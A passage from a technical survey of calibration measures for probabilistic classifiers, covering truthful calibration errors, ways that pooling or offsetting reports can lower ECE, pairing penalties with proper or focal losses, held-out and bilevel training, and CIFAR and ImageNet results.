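A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next prediction has another option. Suppose the forecaster knows that, of 300 outcomes, the first 100 are fair coin flips, the next 100 are certain to be "no" and the last 100 are certain to be "yes". The truthful reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. If 56 of the flips come out "yes", the reports of 0.5 have a gap of 0.06, and since they make up a third of all reports, the ECE is 0.02.

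A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the flips, but then reports 0.5 for 12 of the outcomes it knows will be "no". Now 56 of the 112 outcomes with that report are "yes", exactly half, so the ECE is zero. There are enough certain outcomes to offset any result of the flips, so this forecaster always finishes with an ECE of zero, while the truthful one averages about 0.013.

The example with three long blocks comes from *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier version, which repeats a sequence of one coin flip, one certain "no" and one certain "yes". That paper was also the first to define truthfulness for calibration measures. A measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

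Even a measure that is always zero is truthful, so Haghtalab and colleagues also require completeness and soundness. A measure is complete if its value per case goes to zero for correct forecasts as the sample grows, and sound if it doesn't go to zero for incorrect ones. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly reports 0.5 for fair coin flips still scores 0.25 on each.

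They found that none of the existing calibration measures they examined came close to meeting all three conditions. For the smooth calibration error, a relative of MMCE that measures the worst miscalibration over functions with limited slope, a strategic forecaster has a large advantage on every sequence of independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, not just on contrived sequences. Over $N$ steps, the truthful forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{N}$, while some other strategy keeps the total to a power of $\log N$.

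One remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the steps and average over all subsets. A forecaster then can't tell which earlier errors will count, so it gains little by offsetting them. For any joint distribution of the outcomes, the truthful forecaster's expected error is provably at most a constant times the lowest achievable. The measure is also complete and sound.

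*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) also requires a calibration measure to put a limit on the regret of anyone who acts on each forecast as if it were correct, whatever their aims. Regret is how much better they would have done by acting on the best single fixed probability throughout. Measures that meet this requirement are called decision-theoretic. The best-known example, U-calibration, encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

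Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can be complete, decision-theoretic and truthful on every sequence. On some sequences, a truthful forecaster's total error would grow in proportion to $N$, while a strategic forecaster's would grow only like $\sqrt{N}$. They avoid this by assuming that a little noise perturbs every true probability. Their measure is the largest absolute value of the running total that ESD squares and averages, again on random subsets of the steps. If the density of the perturbed probability never exceeds $1/c$, truthful reporting is optimal under this measure up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$ and a small additive term. For independent outcomes, a constant factor suffices even without noise.

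### A measure that pooling cannot lower

In a batch, the forecaster submits all the reports before seeing any outcome, and there Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness with a small change to ECE. They add up the deviations in each bin, square the total and sum over the bins, without dividing by the number of cases in the bin. For reports $p_t$ and outcomes $y_t$,

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(\sum_{t \in B_m}(p_t - y_t)\Bigr)^2.$$

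On the two-case batch, leaving out the factor $1/N^2$, the results are:

| Reports | ECE | Squared gaps, weighted by bin size | Squared totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6, separate bins | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0 and 1, separate bins | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, one bin | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Squaring makes rounding unprofitable, but pooling still pays as long as each bin's gap is an average. With totals it no longer does. If $q_t$ are the true probabilities and the outcomes are independent, the expected square in each bin is

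$$\Bigl(\sum_{t \in B_m}(p_t - q_t)\Bigr)^2 + \sum_{t \in B_m}q_t(1-q_t).$$

The first term is zero for truthful reports. The second term is the noise. Its sum over the batch is the same however the reports divide the cases into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add. In the example, that sum is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48.

The proof allows the bins, and even their number, to depend on the reports or on chance, but not on the outcomes. If the bins depended on the outcomes, they might group cases whose deviations cancel, and the split into bias and noise would fail. Hartline and colleagues' informal overview includes the number of bins as an extra factor in the formula, but the formal definition does not. With that factor, the truthful reports would receive twice the penalty of the pooled ones, and pooling would again reduce the penalty unless the number of bins was fixed in advance.

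Their main proposal, the averaged two-bin error (ATB), splits the scale from 0 to 1 at a random point, applies the formula to the two bins and averages over all splits. ATB is complete and sound, unlike some truthful measures of this kind. If the whole batch goes into one bin, for instance, opposite errors can cancel, as they do in DCA.

ATB has the same pairwise formula as an older penalty, MMCE², with $1 - |p_i - p_j|$ as the kernel, because that is the probability that a random cut leaves two reports in the same bin. The proof that ATB is truthful works for any kernel that equals 1 when the two reports are equal, including Kumar and colleagues' exponential one. The square of MMCE is therefore truthful on a batch of yes/no forecasts, although Hartline and colleagues write that no earlier measure was. MMCE itself is not truthful, because the square root makes pooling advantageous again.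 On the two-case batch, MMCE is 0.32 for the truthful reports and 0.24 for the pooled ones.

### Does truthfulness reward refinement?

The truthful and pooled reports both score 0.48 in the last column, so the squared totals no longer favour pooling, but they don't penalise it either. A user learns less from two reports of 0.5 than from reports of 0.4 and 0.6. The squared total is still truthful, because truthfulness requires only that no other reports score lower than the true probabilities.

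This exact tie depends on the forecaster knowing which cases are in the batch. Suppose instead that each case is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Some batches then contain two cases with the same probability, and 0.5 is too high for both or too low for both. The truthful predictor still scores 0.48, but the constant now scores 0.50. Hartline and colleagues prove that when cases are drawn at random, only the true probabilities minimise the expected error, and that for a calibrated predictor this error equals its Brier score divided by $N$.

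Expanding the square gives a version for any predictor, if the bin edges are fixed or random:

$$\text{expected batch error} = \frac{\text{Brier score}}{N} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr) \times \text{error with unlimited data}$$

With a batch of one, the squared error is simply the Brier score. As the batch grows, the weight on the Brier score shrinks, and with it the reward for refinement. For the two-group population from earlier, where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the expected ATB is:

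| Batch size | Truthful (0.9 / 0.3) | Overconfident (0.99 / 0.1) | Constant (0.6 / 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.0012 | 0.0123 | 0.0019 |

The truthful predictor scores best at both batch sizes. But in batches of seven or more cases, the constant predictor beats the overconfident one, even though the overconfident one has a much better Brier score. A truthful calibration measure still mainly measures calibration, and in large batches it hardly distinguishes an informative calibrated model from an uninformative one.

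### Several classes and the top label

In a paper first posted in October 2025, Lu and colleagues extend the squared totals to any quantity that is an average over the label distribution. This includes both the separate probability of each class and the full list of probabilities. The outcomes must again be independent of each other, and the bins must not depend on the outcomes.

Top-label calibration, which most training penalties target, does not fit this pattern. A forecaster can change the report so that a different class counts as the prediction, which changes the yes/no question that the measure scores. Suppose a single case has three classes with true probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The truthful confidence is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever of the two possible classes occurs. If the forecaster instead spreads the probability almost evenly, with the impossible class slightly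 ahead, the prediction is always wrong, which removes the noise. The confidence is then about 1/3, so the squared error is only 0.11.

The correction adds the error rate divided by the batch size. For this single case, the totals become 0.75 for the truthful report and 1.11 for the other. Lu and colleagues prove that the corrected measure is truthful. The extra term is at most $1/N$, so it does not affect what the measure detects in large samples.

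They also prove that among calibrated predictors, a truthful measure never gives a more informative predictor a larger expected error. Here, one predictor is more informative than another if its output alone is enough to simulate the other's. To see whether this matters in practice, they compared checkpoints of image classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-100 test images after temperature scaling. With the usual top-label errors, the more accurate checkpoints of one small network could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. With the truthful errors, lower classification error went with lower calibration error at every bin count.

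Their analysis helps explain that stability. For a nearly calibrated model, the truthful error is close to a proper loss divided by $N$, so it ranks such models largely as the proper loss does. Someone who only wants to rank them could use the Brier score directly. Lu and colleagues limit the claim to nearly calibrated models and warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

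### No exact solution for sequences

Hartline and colleagues' proof requires that no report depend on the outcomes in the batch. In a sequence, later reports can depend on earlier outcomes, so a forecaster can choose deviations that cancel the existing ones. In August 2026 Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure for sequences is exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent.

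The argument is simplest for measures that ignore the order of the cases. Suppose $n$ fair coin flips precede $n$ outcomes that are certain to be "yes", and every flip happens to come out "no". A truthful forecaster then has $n$ reports of 0.5 that all ended in "no", which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain outcomes ends up with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" at that value, which looks perfect. Any measure that can tell calibrated records from miscalibrated ones in large samples must score the second record better, so a forecaster who misreports only in this situation does better on average than one who is always truthful. For measures that depend on the order, Gokul and colleagues turn a miscalibrated record into a calibrated one step by step, and show that misreporting must improve the score at one of the steps.

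However, a run of $n$ identical flips has probability only $2^{-n}$, and the gain the proof guarantees is also exponentially small. Gokul and colleagues show that near-exact truthfulness is possible. They take a suitable measure such as the smooth calibration error, subtract a small allowance for sampling error, set any negative result to zero, and add the average squared error with a small weight. The truthful forecaster's expected error is then at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the best achievable, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence gets longer. This also holds for dependent outcomes. The added term is a Brier score, which sets a minimum error that no strategy can avoid by misreporting.

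### From informed forecasters to gradient descent

These theorems are about forecasters who know the true probabilities and can report anything they choose. Training gives a network neither the true probabilities nor the reports that would score best, and only gradient updates change its outputs. We can therefore only infer how far the theorems apply to training.

The finite-sample bias does carry over to training on random batches, which minimises the average penalty per batch rather than the penalty with unlimited data. Enlarging each batch reduces the difference between the two, but averaging over more batches does not remove it. In the usual set-up, a network also computes each output from one input and gives all its outputs for a batch before the penalty uses the labels. This matches the setting of the batch theorems with randomly drawn cases, and the network cannot use later outputs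 in a batch to offset earlier errors.

Gradient descent can push confidences towards the extremes that the penalty rewards. If a bin contains a single prediction that is right with probability $q$, the expected derivative of the absolute gap is $1 - 2q$, whatever the current confidence. For $q = 0.6$, the penalty therefore keeps pushing the confidence up even after it has passed 0.6. Bins with a single prediction are probably common, because a network that is confident about most cases leaves the lower bins nearly empty. DCA has this problem much less, because it puts the whole batch in one bin. With 128 cases, the average confidence that minimises the DCA penalty is within 0.8 percentage points of the true accuracy.

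With hard bins, the gradient omits the effect of moving a prediction to another bin, so training has a harder time following the incentive to pool. Soft bins and kernels add that effect to the gradient. In the earlier example, SB-ECE lowered the confidence of a correct prediction to keep it in the same bin as a wrong one, which is pooling on a small scale. Smoothing a binned penalty may therefore make this kind of gaming easier.

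ESD also removes the distortion, by subtracting the noise. Its expected value on a random batch equals its value with unlimited data, so no misreport can score better on average than the true probabilities. But the constant predictor gets the same expected score as the true probabilities. The squared totals avoid this tie because they retain a small share of the Brier score.

The theorems also assume that each outcome is a fresh random draw, but a training set has the same labels in every epoch. Once a network has memorised them, it gets every training case right, and there is no sampling noise left to exploit by misreporting. The distortions should therefore matter most early in training, or for models too small to memorise their data.

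The most relevant measurements come from Yoon and colleagues, who trained with plain binned ECE and found that the penalty became less effective as batches got smaller. They attributed this to small-sample bias, which is consistent with the arithmetic here. But they did not report whether the small-batch models had become more extreme or more pooled, so the runs don't show that either distortion occurred.

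## How are calibration penalties combined with proper losses?

A constant predictor can minimise a calibration penalty, so developers pair the penalty with a proper loss. Yoon and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \text{log loss}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ did for DCA. Lindenmeyer and colleagues, who fitted a linear map of two logits to ECE, explain why they added log loss. Without it, the fit could set the slopes to zero and use the intercepts to output the class frequencies, which gives a theoretically perfect ECE.

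### When the true probabilities minimise both terms

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to output anything, the proper loss and the calibration penalty don't conflict. The true probabilities have a calibration error of zero, the lowest possible value, and any other outputs have a higher expected loss if the loss is strictly proper. So only the true probabilities minimize the sum of the two terms, whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$, and in this sense the combined objective stays strictly proper.

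The argument holds only if the penalty is zero at the true probabilities. Exact calibration error, MMCE without reweighting, ESD, DCA and MDCA all qualify, but the variant of SB-ECE that Karandikar and colleagues used for training does not. In the earlier example, one bin held equal numbers of calibrated predictions at 0.6 and 0.9, and the penalty was 0.15. Moving each output by $d$ towards the other lowers the penalty by $d$ and raises the Brier score by only $d^2$, so with weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, the total loss is lowest at $d = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the best outputs are 0.65 and 0.85, and from $\lambda = 0.3$ upwards both are 0.75. Narrower bins limit this distortion because they hold only outputs that are already close together.

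### When the terms conflict

Real models are limited. Suppose a model can be only the overconfident predictor of the two-group population (0.99 and 0.1) or the constant one (0.6 for everyone). Under the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times ECE, the totals are

- overconfident: $0.174 + 0.145\lambda$
- constant: $0.240$

The constant predictor wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.455. The threshold depends on both terms:

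| Penalty | With the Brier score | With log loss |
|---|---|---|
| ECE or DCA | 0.455 | 0.386 |
| ESD | 4.3 | 3.6 |

ESD squares its gaps, so its values are smaller and it needs a larger weight for the same effect. A weight that is safe with one penalty may therefore be far too strong with another.

Liang and colleagues mostly gave DCA a weight of 10 to 15, about thirty times the threshold for log loss. Their networks' accuracy did not collapse, presumably because the networks could learn better predictors than these two. If the overconfident model could divide its logits by a temperature, it could reach outputs of about 0.89 and 0.27, with an ECE of 0.02. The constant predictor would then have the lower total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 4.4. A model that can output the true probabilities would have a lower total loss than the constant at any $\lambda$.

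Even a flexible model may not reach the minimum. Suppose it starts by predicting 0.6 for both groups and moves the two outputs apart at the same rate. With exact calibration error and $\lambda = 1$, the total loss does not fall below its starting value of 0.240 until the outputs reach about 0.82 and 0.38. Gradient descent on a smooth surrogate may never get past that barrier.

Finite data are a third source of conflict. The true probabilities do not minimize the expected ECE of a small batch, so adding it to a proper loss moves the minimum of the combined loss away from them. The shift grows with $\lambda$ and shrinks as batches get larger.

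### Focal loss is not a proper loss

Several of the best published results pair a penalty with focal loss instead of log loss. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper, although minimising it still leads to the right choice of class. With two classes and $\gamma = 3$, the output that minimises the expected focal loss is about 0.65 when the true probability is 0.9, and about 0.44 when it is 0.3. The paper shows that the loss can produce both overconfident and underconfident classifiers. It also gives a transformation that recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser, which would turn the 0.65 in this example back into 0.9.

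A calibration penalty can only partly make up for the missing property. On the two-group population, the expected values are:

| Outputs for groups A / B | Focal loss, γ = 3 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 / 0.44 (lowest focal loss) | 0.062 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 (true probabilities) | 0.149 | 0 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 (constant) | 0.099 | 0 |

Both predictors are calibrated, but the uninformative one has the lower focal loss, which could not happen with a proper loss. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.2, giving both groups the same output has a lower total loss than giving them any two different outputs, even with a fully flexible model and unlimited data.

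AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss temperature scaling and properness* (2024) examines why focal loss nevertheless leads to fairly well-calibrated networks. A plausible explanation is that overfitting makes a network too confident on new data, while focal loss lowers its confidence, so the two errors offset each other. How closely they cancel would then depend on the dataset, the network and $\gamma$.

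### Is the penalty needed at all?

A limited model trained on a proper loss can be miscalibrated, even though the true probabilities minimise the loss and are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression on a single input $x$. Cases that end in "no" are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases that end in "yes" between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-curve, and the best one is badly miscalibrated. Cases given a probability of 0.80 end in "yes" half the time, while cases given 0.85 always do.

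This model could have been calibrated by outputting 0.5 everywhere, but log loss moved it away from that solution. The resulting curve is miscalibrated but predicts better than the constant, with a Brier score of about 0.147 compared with 0.25. The true probabilities would score 0.125.

What the logistic model lacks is a way to adjust its own outputs. Lowering everything between 0.5 and 0.81 to 0.5 would reduce its loss, but the model cannot represent that step. Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. Let $\kappa$ be a function that replaces each output $v$ by $\kappa(v)$, such that the change $\kappa(v) - v$ varies no faster than $v$ itself. The post-processing gap is the most that any such smooth adjustment could take off the Brier score:

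$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2] - \inf_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - \kappa(f(X)))^2]$$

They compare it with the smooth calibration error,

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{g}\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,g(f(X))],$$

where $g$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Their theorem says that for every predictor and every distribution of yes/no outcomes,

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

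A model is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much.

Both halves of the proof come from expanding a square. If we add $g(f)$ to every output, the Brier score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,g(f)] + \mathbb{E}[g(f)^2].$$

The middle term lowers the Brier score by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the last term is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let $b = \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,g(f)]$ and add $b\,g(f)$ instead. The middle term is then $-2b^2$ and the last is at most $b^2$, so the Brier score falls by at least $b^2$. Clipping the new outputs to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the Brier score.

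For the overconfident predictor in the two-group population, the smooth calibration error is 0.095. A smooth adjustment can restore the true probabilities, so the gap is 0.174 − 0.150 = 0.024, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.095² = 0.009 and 2 × 0.095 = 0.19. The square weakens the guarantee considerably, because ensuring a smooth calibration error below 0.01 requires that no smooth adjustment lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001. No smooth adjustment improves the constant predictor's Brier score either, so the theorem covers calibration but not refinement.

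For log loss, the same comparison fails if the adjustments act on probabilities, because the possible gain can be arbitrarily larger than the smooth calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the logit instead, by at most 4, and prove a similar pair of bounds. This matches how people normally extend networks, by adding layers before the final conversion to a probability. Moderate temperature scaling is one such logit adjustment.

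The paper offers one theorem and some conjectures about whether deep networks meet the condition. The theorem covers training that minimises the Brier score plus a complexity penalty, such as a fixed amount for each layer. If the family of models includes every smooth adjustment of its members, and an adjustment never raises the penalty by more than $c$, then the best model has a gap of at most $c$ and a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{c}$. The paper conjectures that ordinary gradient descent behaves like this, or that engineers add layers until further layers stop helping.

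All of this concerns the loss on the whole population, but training lowers the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were badly calibrated, and why many newer models trained on very large datasets are not. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the proper loss may be enough to calibrate the network without a penalty. With too little data, the network can memorise its training set, leaving no calibration error there for a penalty to correct.

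### Memorised training data

Log loss lowers calibration error on the data it trains on. Yoon and colleagues plot a typical run in which training ECE approaches zero while test ECE rises. Morosini and colleagues found near-zero training ECE with every method they compared, not only with Muon. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows how misleading training data are for estimating calibration error. The estimate fell as more training cases were mixed into the evaluation sample, and it was close to zero when the sample contained only training cases.

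Karandikar and colleagues recorded both errors for several losses and found that memorisation depends on the setting:

| Dataset | Loss | Training ECE (%) | Test ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.05 | 2.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 0.45 | 6.88 |
| ImageNet | Log loss | 4.34 | 3.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 7.13 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 9.18 | 4.21 |

A penalty on the training images can do almost nothing in the first two rows. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, the network had not memorised its data, so there was an error to correct. Focal loss also leaves an error to correct, because it keeps confidence below accuracy even on images the network classifies correctly. That may be why it works well with the penalty, which then raises confidence on the training data instead of lowering it, as it usually does with log loss.

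Memorisation mostly damages calibration. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) split the validation loss during training into calibration error and refinement, and found that as the model overfitted, refinement stayed fairly flat while calibration error drove the loss up. Correcting that error requires information from images the network has not memorised. Kumar and colleagues reweighted wrong predictions in an early attempt to imitate such images, and later methods held out real ones.

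### Interleaved training

Karandikar and colleagues proposed the simplest way to do this:

1. Split the training set into a large part and a small one. Yoon and colleagues put 10% in the small part.
2. In the first half of each epoch, update the weights to lower log loss on the large part.
3. In the second half, update the same weights to lower the calibration penalty on the small part.
4. Repeat until training ends.

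Yoon and colleagues use a single objective, which adds log loss on one set of data to $\lambda$ times the penalty on the other. They used it for ESD, SB-ECE and MMCE, and dropped MMCE's reweighting because splitting the data addresses the same problem.

The network still makes mistakes on the small part, so its confidence there exceeds its accuracy and the penalty's gradient lowers confidence. In the next epoch, log loss raises confidence again on the memorised images, and the final confidence depends on the balance between these two effects. Karandikar and colleagues suggest the method when training ECE is suspiciously low, for example below 1%.

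Splitting the data this way has two drawbacks. Log loss no longer uses a tenth of the labels, and the small part has no proper loss to counteract the penalty's weaknesses. The penalty lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike, and log loss limits this only indirectly, through the weights that both parts share.

### Tuning a few settings on validation data

Bohdal and colleagues keep the penalty away from the weights altogether. They train the network on log loss with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class by something slightly lower. With $K$ classes and a smoothing level $\omega$, the target for class $k$ is

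$$y_k(1-\omega) + \frac{\omega}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\omega = 0.05$, the true class gets 0.955 and each of the others 0.005. A network that fits these targets has no reason to enlarge its logits without limit. On the other hand, the loss is no longer proper with respect to the original labels, because its minimum is at the smoothed probabilities. How much smoothing will offset the overfitting is hard to know in advance, so the method learns $\omega$ during training:

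1. Draw one batch from the training data and another from a separate validation set.
2. Smooth the training labels with the current $\omega$ and take one step on the log loss.
3. Compute DECE on the validation batch, with unsmoothed labels.
4. Work out how a slightly different $\omega$ would have changed the step, and through it the DECE, and adjust $\omega$ accordingly.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation contains another. To save computation, step 4 backpropagates through only one update and only the network's last layer. The method can use a single $\omega$ or one for each class.

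An ablation compared different objectives for the two levels on an 18-layer network. All figures are percentages:

| Loss for the weights | Validation objective for ω | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Error rate, CIFAR-10 | Error rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | no smoothing | 4.23 | 8.79 | 4.99 | 22.85 |
| Log loss + DECE | no smoothing | 3.80 | 4.40 | 10.24 | 29.49 |
| Log loss | DECE | 1.37 | 3.43 | 5.17 | 24.04 |
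| Log loss | log loss | 1.54 | 4.66 | 5.17 | 24.27 |
| Log loss | MMCE | 37.69 | 26.14 | 5.30 | 23.94 |

Moving DECE from the training loss to the validation objective avoided most of the drop in accuracy. But tuning $\omega$ with plain log loss on the validation data gave about 94% of the improvement in ECE on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit therefore came from label smoothing and held-out data rather than the calibration penalty.

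With MMCE, the network had an ECE of 38% on CIFAR-10 while being right about 95% of the time, which is possible only if it was severely underconfident. Its average confidence was about 57% if it was underconfident throughout, and about 50% on CIFAR-100 under the same assumption. The reweighted version of MMCE, which Bohdal and colleagues used as a baseline elsewhere in the paper, is lowest at a confidence of 50% when all predictions share one confidence. If they used the same version here, the network almost exactly minimized the validation objective even though its probabilities were wrong.

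Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, give the outer level more freedom by letting it choose a separate $\gamma$ for every image. The main network trains on focal loss, and a small second network chooses $\gamma$ from the main network's internal features. The second network learns from a smooth calibration error on validation batches, which compares each confidence with a kernel-weighted accuracy of its neighbours. With an infinitely narrow kernel, this measure becomes the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, not the Brier score as the paper states, because the formula takes absolute values. That difference is the improper loss that pushes probabilities to 0 or 1, so the kernel must not be too narrow.

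*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies the two-level idea to language models but does not use calibration error in either objective. The lower level trains the weights on log loss. The upper level adjusts a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary to make predictions on held-out inputs as uncertain as possible, provided the weights stay close to optimal for the task. The upper objective rewards uncertainty even when it is unwarranted, so the outcome depends on how close to optimal the weights must stay.

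### A bilevel method without a penalty

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, dropped both the penalty and the held-out data. Ordinary recalibration fits a calibrator, such as a temperature, after the network is fixed. They argue that the calibrator should instead influence which network training finds, because many different networks fit the training data equally well and some may be easier to calibrate than others. They describe this as a game in which the calibrator, the leader, moves first and the network, the follower, responds.

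Solving such a game exactly would be expensive, so they make two simplifications. Leader and follower both minimise log loss, and both use the same training batch. Each step then consists of two updates:

$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - r_{\text{cal}}\,\nabla_{\text{cal}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - r_{\text{net}}\,\nabla_{\text{net}} L, \qquad r_{\text{cal}} < r_{\text{net}}$$

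Here $L$ is the log loss of the batch and the $r$'s are learning rates. The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or a few layers. It can also be the network's existing last layer, in which case the method amounts to training that layer more slowly than the rest.

These simplifications remove most of the game. Both updates follow the gradient of the same function on the same batch, so the method has exactly the same stationary points as ordinary training and differs only in the path it takes. The leader's incentive is also wrong on a memorised training set. If the model classifies every training case correctly, lowering the temperature always reduces log loss, whereas fitting the temperature to held-out data would raise it. A low learning rate delays the fall in temperature, and updating the last layer slowly may limit how fast the logits grow, but the theory of such games does not establish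 that the result will be calibrated.

The evidence is therefore empirical. Kalampalikis and colleagues judge their models by accuracy, log loss and Brier score, which a model could not satisfy by reporting a constant confidence. On three image datasets, the joint versions generally matched or beat the same calibrators fitted afterwards, and the remaining differences were mostly within the noise. In one exception, a matrix calibrator on CIFAR-10 did better when fitted to held-out data. They also report that the choice of calibrator made very little difference, which fits the view that the learning rates matter more than the leader's role.

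### Validation data can be overfitted too

Every method that sets data aside reuses those data, so a measure computed on them gradually stops being an independent check. Binned ECE is especially easy to overfit because many different sets of predictions have an error of zero, as *h-calibration* points out. When that paper fitted a recalibration function directly to ECE, the error fell on the fitting data but not on test data.

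The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a function may choose one confidence for each of 15 equally full bins. It can set every confidence to the bin's observed accuracy and reach an ECE of exactly zero on the fitting data. If the true accuracy in each bin is 80%, the average gap that remains is:

| Cases used for fitting | ECE on those cases | Average true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5.5 points |
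| 5,000 | 0 | 1.7 points |

The more freedom the fitted part has, the greater the risk that it overfits the set-aside data. Bohdal and colleagues' method tunes 1 or 100 smoothing levels on CIFAR-100. They also tried tuning 51,300 regularisation strengths, about ten per validation image, and the test ECE was about as low as with 100 smoothing levels, so tuning many settings does not always cause overfitting. Interleaved training carries the most risk because the penalty can change every weight in the network, and the network may become less confident about the set-aside images in particular. Every method needs a final evaluation on data that was not used for training or tuning. Bohdal and colleagues used one part of the original training data to tune $\omega$ and another to decide when to stop, and kept the test set for the final evaluation.

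### Fitting only the temperature

A calibration penalty can be used without changing the network's weights. Karandikar and colleagues apply temperature scaling to a trained model, but choose the temperature that minimises SB-ECE, rather than log loss, on held-out data. This gave a lower ECE than standard temperature scaling in most of their comparisons.

A single temperature parameter leaves little room for gaming because it cannot move two predictions independently. It can make all the confidences equal only at the extremes. A very large temperature drives them towards $1/K$, and one close to zero drives them towards 1. The ECE is then the gap between that value and the model's accuracy, so neither extreme scores well unless the model is close to guessing or almost always right. In the two-group population, fitting the overconfident predictor's temperature to ECE gives about 2.1, compared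 with 2.2 for log loss, and the resulting Brier scores differ by about 0.0002. The penalty does not need a proper loss beside it here, because the network has already been trained with one.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Karandikar and colleagues judge both temperatures by calibration measures, and the new method's temperature was fitted to such a measure. Log loss on the test data would have shown whether this fitting made the predictions worse in other ways.

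*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* fits a separate temperature for each image to a soft-binned ECE. The plain version oscillated late in training because the gradient of the absolute value keeps its full size until the gap closes. Replacing the absolute value with a function that is rounded near zero made the fitting stable. Each prediction still has its own temperature, though, and can take almost any confidence above $1/K$, so a sufficiently flexible choice of temperatures could give every image the same confidence and reproduce mean replacement.

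## What do experiments with image models show?

In 2021 Karandikar and colleagues compared several calibration penalties on three image datasets and reported large reductions in ECE. More recent results suggest that recalibration achieves most of this reduction with less compute.

### The 2021 comparison

"Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks" reports experiments with a 28-layer wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The CIFAR experiments used log loss, focal loss or squared error as the main loss, each tried alone and with each of four penalties: MMCE, AvUC, and the paper's own SB-ECE and S-AvUC. The ImageNet experiments used only log loss, which had done better there than the other two. All figures are averages over ten runs.

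Unlike the usual ECE, their version puts the same number of predictions in every bin and takes the square root of the average squared gap, which makes large gaps count for more. If nine of ten bins have a gap of 1 percentage point and the tenth has a gap of 10, the average absolute gap is 1.9 points, while their version gives 3.3. Their figures therefore tend to be higher than those in other papers.

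| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 78.7 | 9.10 | 5.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss + MMCE | 77.2 | 4.77 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 78.3 | 4.66 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + SB-ECE | 78.6 | 2.30 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + S-AvUC | 78.1 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 95.5 | 5.59 | 1.95 |
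| CIFAR-10 | Log loss + MMCE | 95.0 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 95.0 | 5.45 | 2.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss + SB-ECE | 95.1 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss + S-AvUC | 94.4 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet | Log loss | 75.8 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Log loss + MMCE | 75.2 | 3.12 | 2.18 |
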